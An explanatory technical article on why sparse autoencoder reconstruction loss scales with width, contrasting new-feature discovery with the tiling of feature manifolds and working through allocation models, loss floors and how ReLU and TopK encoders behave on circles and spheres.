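# Manifold tiling and the scaling laws of sparse autoencoders

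## What do sparse autoencoder scaling laws measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or the inside of a quotation. SAEs are a standard tool of interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. The largest SAEs have tens of millions of directions. As the number of directions grows, the reconstruction error falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, but the reason for this is less clear.

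### Activation vectors, encoders and decoders

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, which the next layers take as input. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning. One proposed reason is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Under superposition, the network represents more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and a reading along one direction also picks up other features. If only a few features are active at a time, a larger set of directions can in principle separate them.

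An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into N hidden values z, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximation x̂. In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, the equations are:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and its column in W_dec is its decoder direction. x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the values in z, plus b. N is the SAE's width, also called its dictionary size, and is usually many times the number of entries in x.

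Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty or another way to encourage sparsity, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could copy its input without separating it into features.

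The L1 penalty has the side effect of pulling every latent's value toward zero, because it grows with the size of the values as well as with the number of active latents. TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the sparsity level directly. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it, leaving the others unchanged. The number of active latents therefore varies from token to token, and researchers report its average, L0. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ only in their activation function. All of them approximate an activation vector by a sparse sum of fixed directions.

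An SAE's width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, they reduced the share to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

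### Latents and features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes SAEs with "up to 34 million features". That number is the width of the dictionary. Only about 12 million of its latents were alive, and even that figure is a count of latents rather than features. Shi and colleagues distinguish between the two terms, following the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The Gemma Scope team warns that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

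A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a variable that the studied network represents in its activations, whether or not any SAE has a latent for it. One latent is enough to capture a feature when the feature is a single direction that is absent on most inputs and present with some strength on the others.

Some features need more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps each input where the feature is active to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift of that space splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might not qualify, since they could vary independently. The days of the week appear to qualify. In GPT-2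 small and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the activations for Monday to Sunday lie in calendar order around a circle, and the two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other.

A feature manifold is a feature whose values trace a continuous curve or surface spanning more than one dimension of activation space. The days of the week are the usual example, though they may not be a good one. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether any activations in Llama-3.1-8B fall between the days on the circle they form. Varying the clock time in sentences about a given day moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. They concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states. If they are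 right, a handful of latents could cover the days, and further latents would have little to represent between them.

A better example is the number of characters in the current line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track to place line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that they form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The paper also examined the curve with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Ten of the crosscoder's 10 million latents followed the character count, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two or three were active at once, and together the ten reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each decoder direction.

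This is tiling, in which many latents represent one feature manifold and each is active on a limited region of it. The alternative, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call capture in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, is for a small fixed group of latents to span the whole space containing the manifold, with the same group active at every point. Capture uses few latents in total but needs several active on each input, so Engels and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty discourages it. An SAE generally needs both latents active to reconstruct a point on a circle from two directions that span its plane. With many directions pointing at different parts of the circle, it can approximate the point with fewer active latents, and adding directions improves the approximation, as toy experiments on a single circle confirm.

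The network represents a single variable, character count, so it would be a mistake to count the ten latents for it as ten features, even though each latent has a sensible description on its own.

### The joint scaling law

SAE scaling laws go back to at least April 2024, when Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*. Their loss combined reconstruction error and sparsity. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, held sparsity fixed and measured only reconstruction error, which makes the effect of width easier to isolate. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations until the loss converged. They also tried training each SAE to the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of compute, but thought this comparison less principled because researchers want an SAE for its latents, while a language model is useful for its predictions.

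Their loss is a normalised squared error. They divide the SAE's error by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than the average. The fitted law has a part that falls with width and a part that does not:

L(N, k) = exp(a + b ln k + c ln N + g ln k ln N) + exp(z + h ln k)

| Coefficient | Value for GPT-4 | What it sets |
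|---|---|---|
| a | −0.50 | Overall size of the reducible part |
| b | 0.26 | Direct effect of the sparsity level k |
| c | −0.017 | Direct effect of the width N |
| g | −0.042 | How much faster the loss falls with width as k rises |
| z | −1.32 | Overall size of the loss floor |
| h | −0.085 | How the floor falls as k rises |

Gao and colleagues write the six coefficients as α, β_k, β_n, γ, ζ and η. For a fixed k, the first exponential is a power law in width with exponent e = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, so nearly all the benefit of width comes through the interaction with k. The positive sign of b would, on its own, mean that more active latents make reconstruction worse, but the interaction term outweighs it at any width above about 500 latents, which covers every SAE of practical interest.

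Take k = 50. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, which gives an exponent of 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.91 = 0.181, and the law becomes:

L ≈ 1.68 × N^−0.181 + 0.19

At 16 million latents, the reducible part of the loss is about 0.08 and the floor is about 0.19, so the SAE would leave roughly 27% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Doubling the width again would remove 12% of the reducible part but less than 4% of the total loss. Halving the reducible part would take about 46 times as many latents, or more than 700 million.

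The floor also makes the curve look flatter. At 131,072 latents and the same k, the reducible part of the loss is about 0.20, roughly equal to the floor. The total loss falls from 0.39 at that size to 0.27 at 16 million latents. A straight line through those two totals on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 0.07, well under half of the fitted exponent.

These figures are the formula's predictions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the series used to fit the width law.

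Gao and colleagues expected the loss to keep falling toward zero as width increased, because an SAE of unlimited width can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly. But the fit was substantially worse without a constant term, which acts as a floor on the loss. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the loss from the less structured ones falls more slowly as width increases. In a test on 768-dimensional random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Over a limited range of widths, a loss component that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant. It is therefore safest to treat the fitted floor as a description of the widths tested, since it may not be a true limit.

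The law also holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends had clearly bent by k = 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens. The GPT-4 coefficients come from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and Zaher and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether the law held at other layers. Gao and colleagues saw the slope change with the size of the language model and the activation function.

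### Discovery or tiling

The usual reading of the curve is that wider SAEs find more features. Gao and colleagues motivate very wide SAEs on the grounds that language models learn many concepts, so an SAE needs many latents to recover them all. On this reading, common features would get latents first, and each increase in width would add rarer ones. The loss would fall slowly because each new feature occurs on fewer tokens than the last. A dictionary of 34 million latents, excluding the dead ones, would be roughly an inventory of the network's concepts, and the exponent would depend on how quickly those concepts become rare.

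Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) offer a competing interpretation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Extra latents might divide manifolds that the SAE already represents into ever smaller pieces. The loss would still fall smoothly, but the number of distinct features with at least one latent would grow far more slowly than the SAE's width. The scaling exponent would then reflect the shape of a few common manifolds and carry little information about rare concepts.

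Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case of this in a footnote. An SAE with unlimited width and only one active latent per token can reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole activation space. They call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The SAE in effect tiles the space without identifying any features. No one trains such an SAE, but the example shows that falling loss does not by itself require discovering any.

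The scaling curve alone also can't be used to tell whether it comes from latents discovering new features or tiling manifolds more finely. The loss is an average over tokens, so it can drop by the same amount when a latent picks up a rare feature as when a latent slightly reduces the error on a common manifold. Both processes can occur in the same SAE, with some latents going to new features and others to finer tiles. Michaud and colleagues did not resolve which dominates in SAEs trained on real networks.

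## Why would loss follow a power law if every new latent found a new feature?

On the discovery reading, where each new latent finds a new feature, the loss follows a power law if the feature frequencies do. Michaud and colleagues derive this from an allocation model that treats training an SAE as dividing N latents among the network's features. The model also applies to feature manifolds, so both readings of the scaling curve depend on its assumptions.

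### From reconstruction to allocation

The model treats an activation vector as a sum of features:

x = Σ_i S_i f_i

Here f_i is the value of feature i, a list of d_i numbers, and the matrix S_i maps that value into the feature's own subspace of activation space. A feature that is a single direction has d_i = 1, and a circular feature has d_i = 2. The probability p_i that f_i is nonzero is small for every feature, so only a few features contribute to any one vector.

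Michaud and colleagues then make three assumptions:

- Each latent serves one feature and is active only when that feature is present.
- The latent's decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace.
- The subspaces of different features are orthogonal.

The loss then splits into one term per feature. The sparsity penalty, whether L0 or L1, is a sum over latents. Because each latent represents a single feature, latents for absent features add nothing to the penalty, and the remaining terms can be grouped by the feature they represent.

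The reconstruction error is harder to split, because squaring a sum normally produces cross terms. Let x̂_i be the part of the reconstruction that comes from feature i's latents. The total error is then the sum of the separate errors S_i f_i − x̂_i. Each separate error lies in its own feature's subspace, because the decoder directions do. The subspaces are orthogonal, so the errors are at right angles to one another and Pythagoras' theorem applies:

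‖x − x̂‖² = Σ_i ‖S_i f_i − x̂_i‖²

The last step is to average over tokens. Feature i adds to the loss only on the fraction p_i of tokens where it is present. Let L_i(n) be the lowest average loss, error plus penalty, that n latents can reach on those tokens. This is the per-feature loss curve. Training then becomes a budgeting problem:

minimise Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ_i n_i = N

The features don't have to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when features tend to occur together. The model does assume that training finds the best allocation.

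It fits TopK SAEs less well, including the ones behind the GPT-4 scaling law. TopK has no sparsity penalty to divide among features. Only k latents can be active on each token, so latents for different features compete, and the loss on one feature can depend on which others are present.

### Where the assumptions fail

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate these assumptions but accept them "for the sake of expedience". Orthogonality is the most clearly false. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, so if the assumption were literally true, GPT-2 small could have no more than 768 features, and an SAE would have no superposition to undo. The assumption makes more sense as an approximation for features that overlap only slightly.

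Even slight overlaps bring back the cross terms, and some SAEs can take advantage of the overlaps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known. As Shi and colleagues describe, the benchmark packs 16,384 feature directions into 768 dimensions and trains SAEs with only 4,096 latents. SAEs with matching-pursuit encoders, which pick latents one at a time to fit the remaining part of the vector, used the overlaps to improve reconstruction without recovering the true features. This couldn't happen in the allocation model, where a latent can lower the loss only by representing its own feature.

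Feature absorption breaks the assumption about decoder directions, even when the features are orthogonal. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only alongside the more common feature 0. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both directions, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present.

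The SAE does this because it lowers the L1 sparsity penalty. On those tokens, one latent now activates instead of two. With decoder directions of length 1, the total activation drops from 2 to √2, so the penalty falls by 29% with no loss of accuracy. Feature 0's contribution to the loss now depends on whether feature 1 is present, so the loss is no longer a sum of separate terms for each feature. This example still has as many latents as features, four of each.

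Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not fire on "short", because the latent for "short" had absorbed the S direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in another toy hierarchy, where a standard SAE's parent latent did not fire when its children did.

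Composed features violate the assumption that each latent represents one feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". A small SAE might similarly use one latent for two features that usually occur together. They argue that the incentive to do this is limited, because describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk". The SAE would need two latents anyway, and would do better with one for each feature.

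### One latent per feature

The allocation problem is easy to solve when every feature is discrete, meaning a single direction that is either absent or present with strength 1. With no latent, the squared error on such a feature is 1 and the penalty is 0. With one latent, the error is 0 and the penalty is λ, which is less than 1. Further latents don't help. So L_i(0) = 1, and L_i(n) = λ for any n of 1 or more. (Under an L1 penalty the SAE can do slightly better by shrinking the latent's value, which gives λ − λ²/4, but the curve is still a single step.)

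The first latent on feature i therefore lowers the loss by p_i(1 − λ), and a second doesn't lower it any further. If a latent served a rare feature while a more common one had none, moving it to the common feature would lower the loss. So the best SAE gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and the discovery count D(N), the number of features with at least one latent, equals N.

To get the loss, number the features from most to least common and add up both groups:

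L(N) = λ Σ_{i≤N} p_i + Σ_{i>N} p_i = λ Σ_i p_i + (1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i

The first term on the right does not depend on N. The second is the reducible loss, which comes from features that have no latent yet. Now suppose that frequencies follow a power law, p_i = C i^−(1+α), where α is positive and C is a constant. For large N, an integral approximates the sum:

Σ_{i>N} p_i ≈ C ∫_N^∞ u^−(1+α) du = (C/α) N^−α

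So the reducible loss is proportional to N^−α. Each feature contributes a single sudden drop, but there are so many small drops that the curve looks smooth.

With α = 0.5, making an SAE ten times as wide leaves 10^−0.5, or about 32%, of the reducible loss, and making it a hundred times as wide leaves 10%. Halving the reducible loss takes four times as many latents.

The loss can become very small while most features are still missing, so a low loss is no evidence that few features remain. With α = 0.5 and a width of one million, the features without a latent would account for only about 0.08% of all feature occurrences, even though the model has infinitely many of them.

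The discrete model does not reproduce the whole GPT-4 scaling law. The model's constant term comes entirely from the sparsity penalty, so reconstruction error should fall to zero, but Gao and colleagues needed a floor to fit it. Their fitted width exponent also rises with k, while the discrete model's exponent, α, describes the network's features and should not change with an SAE setting.

### The quantization model

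The same argument had appeared earlier, applied to language models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a theory of why these models improve smoothly with size. In this theory, networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently used, and the frequencies follow a power law with exponent −(1+α). If learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the examples that use it, a network with n quanta has an expected loss of a plus a term proportional to (b − a)n^−α. Replacing quanta with features, b with 1 and a with λ gives the SAE result. The 2023 derivation assumed that each example used a single quantum, whereas the SAE model allows several features per token because orthogonality lets their losses add.

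The 2023 paper tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks solved each subtask only above a certain size, which was generally larger for rarer subtasks, but the average loss fell smoothly as network size increased.

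The evidence from real language models was weaker. In the Pythia models, loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.083 for quanta frequency against rank. Clusters of tokens that the smallest model appeared to predict in similar ways gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Predictions of most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of all at once. The paper called discreteness probably its riskiest assumption. The SAE version also relies on this assumption, because it treats each feature's loss curve as a single step.

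### Do SAEs find common features first?

The best-known evidence that SAEs find features in order of frequency comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked whether each SAE had latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies.

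For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five latents with the highest activation on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. They estimated how common each concept was by counting its name in text similar to the SAE's training data, which overcounts concepts whose names have other meanings, such as "lead".

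Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The probability that an SAE had a latent for a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of live latents. For the widest SAE, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. This cutoff was similar across categories, and rescaling frequency by the number of live latents made the curves for the three SAEs roughly overlap. The curves were more gradual than the sharp cutoff the discrete model predicts, but imprecise word counts and human ratings would blur even a sharp cutoff.

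The rate at which the cutoff falls is harder to reconcile with the worked example. In the discrete model, the cutoff is the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent, and it is proportional to N^−(1+α). The widest SAE had about 11 times as many live latents as the narrowest, so with α = 0.5 the cutoff should have fallen nearly 40-fold. It fell roughly 11-fold, which would put α close to 0. That value corresponds to Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to this law. Alternatively, α could be larger, with some latents going to something other than new features. Common features would still get latents first if manifolds took up many of the latents, so the order alone does not establish that D(N) = N.

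Other latents can together carry the information about a feature that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The discrete model excludes this possibility because it assigns the full loss of 1 to any feature without its own latent.

Synthetic data lets researchers directly count the features an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features with overlapping directions in 100 dimensions, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So the SAEs mainly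 found common features, as the discrete model predicts, but D(N) fell far short of N even though the data contained no manifolds. The most common 7–9% of features account for 50–60% of all feature occurrences, which helps explain how SAEs that found so few features could reconstruct so much. However, twenty active features is a lot for 100 dimensions, and real activation vectors have many more dimensions.

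The order can also hold without orthogonality. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs of increasing width approximately recover a growing set of the most common features. They assume one-dimensional features whose sparse combinations remain distinguishable, a suitable sparsity level, and data in which each feature sometimes occurs without any given other. A variant of the theorem covers hierarchies, where the last condition fails.

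If the theorem applies to real networks, features found by a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes, as if they had split into narrower ones, and then returned in the largest SAEs.

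## How does one manifold absorb many latents?

A discrete feature's loss curve drops in a single step, but a manifold's can keep falling long after the first few latents. How far and how fast it falls depends on the manifold's shape and the rule that selects the active latents.

### Tiling a circle

Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and its n decoder directions, each of length 1, are evenly spaced around the same circle. Three directions are enough to reach every point with positive weights. Further latents can lower the L1 penalty of an ideal reconstruction, but they can't make it more accurate.

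The cheapest exact reconstruction of a point combines the two decoder directions on either side of it. If the point lies at an angle φ from the midpoint between them, the two weights add up to cos φ / cos(π/n). This sum is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and largest halfway between two of them. Its average over the circle is:

average L1 cost = tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The perimeter of a regular n-sided polygon drawn around a circle has the same ratio to the circle's circumference. As n grows, the polygon approaches the circle and the ratio approaches 1.

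| Latents (n) | Average L1 cost | Excess over 1 | Lowest penalised loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.273 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.055 | 0.103 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 | 0.098 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.0975 |

The excess is roughly 3.3/n², so doubling the number of latents cuts it to about a quarter. The last column accounts for the L1 penalty, which slightly shrinks latent values.

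Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this circle and showed the solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents. In the wider SAEs, each latent fired on a shorter arc, and the total loss was slightly lower. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. This agrees with the calculation, where going from 4 latents to 24 at λ = 0.1 achieves about 98% of the improvement possible from adding any number of latents.

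A trained SAE can't match the formula exactly. Exact reconstruction requires each latent's value to peak sharply at its own decoder direction, but on a circle, a ReLU latent's value is a cosine wave with the lower part cut off, which has a rounded peak. The SAE therefore has either some reconstruction error or more overlap between latents, so its loss may fall more slowly than the formula implies.

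### Hollow spheres

The same paper extends the experiment to higher-dimensional hollow spheres. Each SAE was trained on a single sphere of radius 1, so all its latents were available for one manifold. Training ran for 12,000 steps of 2,048 points each, with λ = 0.1. The L1 penalty multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector, because an SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing small values with long decoder vectors.

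The higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss on spheres of dimension 6 to 8 fell with a slope of roughly 0.05 on logarithmic axes. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in latents removes about 21% of the loss.

Michaud and colleagues use this slope to estimate β, the tiling exponent in their assumption that loss on a manifold falls as n^−β. In their model, common manifolds take most of the latents when β is smaller than the frequency exponent α. But 0.05 is the slope of the total loss, which includes a penalty that no dictionary can avoid.

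### The floor under the measured slope

The size of the unavoidable part follows from a short argument. Suppose the latent values for a point on the unit sphere add up to s. Decoder directions of length 1 can then produce a vector no longer than s, so the squared error is at least (1 − s)². The penalised loss is therefore at least:

(1 − s)² + λs

This is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2, where it equals λ − λ²/4. For λ = 0.1 the minimum is 0.0975, the same as the loss on a discrete feature that has its own latent. The SAEs in these experiments also had a decoder offset, but an offset can't lower the average for points spread evenly over a sphere, because it brings some points closer to the starting point of the reconstruction and moves others further away.

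There is also a limit on how high the curve can start. An SAE can represent a d-dimensional sphere with a basis, using two latents for each axis, one for each direction. At λ = 0.1, this reduces the loss from 1, its value without any latents, to about 0.19 in six dimensions (12 latents) and about 0.21 in eight (16 latents). The basis therefore removes about 80% of the loss, and all later tiling can at most roughly halve what remains. A power law with a slope of 0.05 can't continue indefinitely, because it would eventually fall below the floor.

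Subtracting the floor changes the exponent considerably. The table shows how fast the reducible part of the loss must have fallen, given the measured slope of 0.05 and three possible values for the loss at 100 latents.

| Assumed loss at 100 latents | Implied loss at 10,000 latents | Exponent of the reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.159 | 0.11 |
| 0.16 | 0.127 | 0.16 |
| 0.14 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

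An SAE with 100 latents should do at least as well as a basis with 12 or 16. If it does, the exponent of the reducible part is at least 0.10, twice the measured slope, and it could be several times larger.

Only the reducible part of the loss matters for allocation. Moving a latent from one manifold to another changes the loss only through differences such as L_i(n) − L_i(n + 1), and a constant floor cancels in these. Fitting the curve without a floor term therefore makes β look smaller, and tiling look like more of a threat to rare features, than fitting it with the floor removed.

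This is a derivation, and Michaud and colleagues did not fit a floor to their sphere curves. But the same correction has been observed in real activations. Zaher and colleagues derive a formula for it, and adding a floor raised the fitted exponent from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40 at three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Geometry gives an independent estimate of how fast the reducible part should eventually fall. In d dimensions, the polygon around the circle becomes a solid around a sphere, with one flat face for each of the N decoder directions. The average L1 penalty for exact reconstruction equals the solid's mean width divided by the sphere's. *Dual volume approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2026) shows that the excess width of the best such solid shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(d−1)). For the circle, where d = 2, this is the n^−2 found above. If d counts the dimensions of the surrounding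 space, the decay exponent is 0.4 for d = 6 and about 0.29 for d = 8.

Both values are far above 0.05, and the floor may not account for the whole gap. The theoretical rate holds only for large N. A related bound in the same paper applies once N exceeds (Cd)^((d−1)/2), where C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1, the threshold is about 88 for d = 6 and 1,450 for d = 8, and a larger constant could raise it above 10,000. The geometry also assumes ideal weights, which a ReLU encoder can only approximate. So the experiments don't determine β for hollow spheres, but they probably underestimate it.

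### Varying the radius

Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the origin between 0.5 and 2, so the data formed a thick shell instead of a surface. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. On an eight-dimensional shell, that means about 16 latents, whereas the SAEs could use thousands on the hollow sphere.

They suggest that these SAEs learned the basis solution, with a positive and a negative latent for each axis. They say this result is probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't distort SAE scaling, because they expect features in real networks to vary in strength.

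If the encoder could choose the best weights for each point, extra latents would reduce the L1 penalty by the same proportion on a thick shell as on a hollow sphere. Doubling a point's distance from the origin doubles every weight in its exact reconstruction, whatever the decoder directions are, so the ratio between the basis's L1 penalty and a fine tiling's is the same at every radius. The obstacle to tiling a thick shell is therefore more likely to be the encoder than a smaller potential gain.

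A ReLU latent fires when the projection of the activation vector onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. On a hollow sphere, this selects a cap of fixed size, which can serve as a tile. The radius varies within a shell, and the size of the cap varies with it. With a threshold of 0.45, a latent fires on points within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 0.5, within 63 degrees at radius 1, and within 77 degrees at radius 2. The same latent therefore covers a small tile for weak activations and nearly half the space for strong ones. Only a threshold of zero selects the same angles at every radius, and it selects half the space.

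With zero thresholds, extra latents bring no benefit at all. In the plane, an SAE with an even number n of evenly spaced latents can reconstruct every point exactly by giving each latent this value:

z_j = (4/n) max(0, x · d_j)

where d_j is the latent's decoder direction. The average L1 cost on the unit circle is then 4/π, or 1.273, whether n is 4, 8 or 1,000. That is the cost of the four-latent basis in the first table.

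Other encoder directions can't improve on this. Let w_j be the encoder vector of latent j, so that z_j = max(0, w_j · x). Exact reconstruction of both x and −x requires the products w_j · d_j to add up to 4. Since each d_j has length 1, the lengths of the encoder vectors must add up to at least 4. Latent j averages ‖w_j‖/π around the circle, so these averages add up to at least 4/π. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, and the minimum is always the total for a basis. Two latents per dimension are enough to reach it, which matches the point where the measured loss levelled off.

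This explanation is an inference from how the encoder works. It assumes zero thresholds and exact reconstruction, but a trained SAE can have some reconstruction error if that lowers the penalty enough. The calculation also doesn't cover JumpReLU SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues trained with a different sparsity penalty. But JumpReLU also compares a projection with a threshold, so if the explanation is right, these SAEs should show a similar plateau.

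One theoretical result is hard to reconcile with a plateau at two latents per dimension. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), adding directions within a subspace lowers the standard SAE objective even when the decoder already contains a basis for it. If a decoder contains a basis and duplicates of some of its directions, a continuous path leads from there to a strictly lower loss. Perhaps the improvement is too small to see, or training settles on a basis even though better solutions exist. Starting training from a tiled solution and checking whether the tiling persists would help distinguish a limit of the encoder from a failure of optimisation.

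### TopK selects by angle

The plateau may not carry over to TopK SAEs, the type used for the GPT-4 scaling law. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activation space where a latent fires under each SAE design. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, it is a union of "hyperpyramids", which separate points by angle.

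The difference arises because latents compete to be among the k largest. If the encoder adds no separate offset to each latent, doubling an activation vector doubles all of its projections, so the same k latents are still selected. Their values double, and so does the reconstruction. A TopK latent can therefore keep the same angular tile at every radius, so variation in radius alone should not stop a TopK SAE from tiling.

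Whether tiling lowers the loss depends on k. TopK has no L1 penalty, so using a basis adds no penalty once enough latents can be active together. On a circle with k = 2, four latents can reconstruct every point perfectly, and a fifth doesn't lower the loss. With k = 1, the SAE has to approximate each point using the nearest decoder direction. On the unit circle, the squared error with n latents is then about 3.3/n², so every additional latent reduces it.

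The same holds in higher dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* shows that when fewer than d_i latents can be active on a d_i-dimensional feature, the number of directions required grows without bound as the permitted error shrinks. Once k reaches d_i, a basis of d_i directions is enough. When only one latent can be active on a sphere, the average shortfall between a point and its projection onto the nearest decoder direction shrinks as N^(−2/(d−1)), the same exponent as for the L1 cost. This rate follows from a theorem by Glasauer and Gruber, which *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2025) restates.

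A language model's features must share the k active latents, so even when k is 50 or 100, a manifold may have fewer active latents than dimensions, in which case tiling could be useful.

Experiments support parts of this reasoning. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on mixtures of 48 synthetic manifolds, four present at a time. The manifolds included circles, spheres and flat disks, whose points vary in distance from the centre. At low k, the SAEs split manifolds across unrelated groups of latents. At intermediate k, compact groups spanned each manifold's subspace, and at high k, many redundant latents fired on each point. So k affects which solution an SAE learns, but all of these SAEs had the same width, so the experiment doesn't show how loss changes with width.

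The paper also maps which latent responds most strongly at points around the days-of-the-week circle in Llama-3.1-8B. TopK latents divide that region by angle, and latents trained with an L1 penalty divide it along linear boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues would expect.

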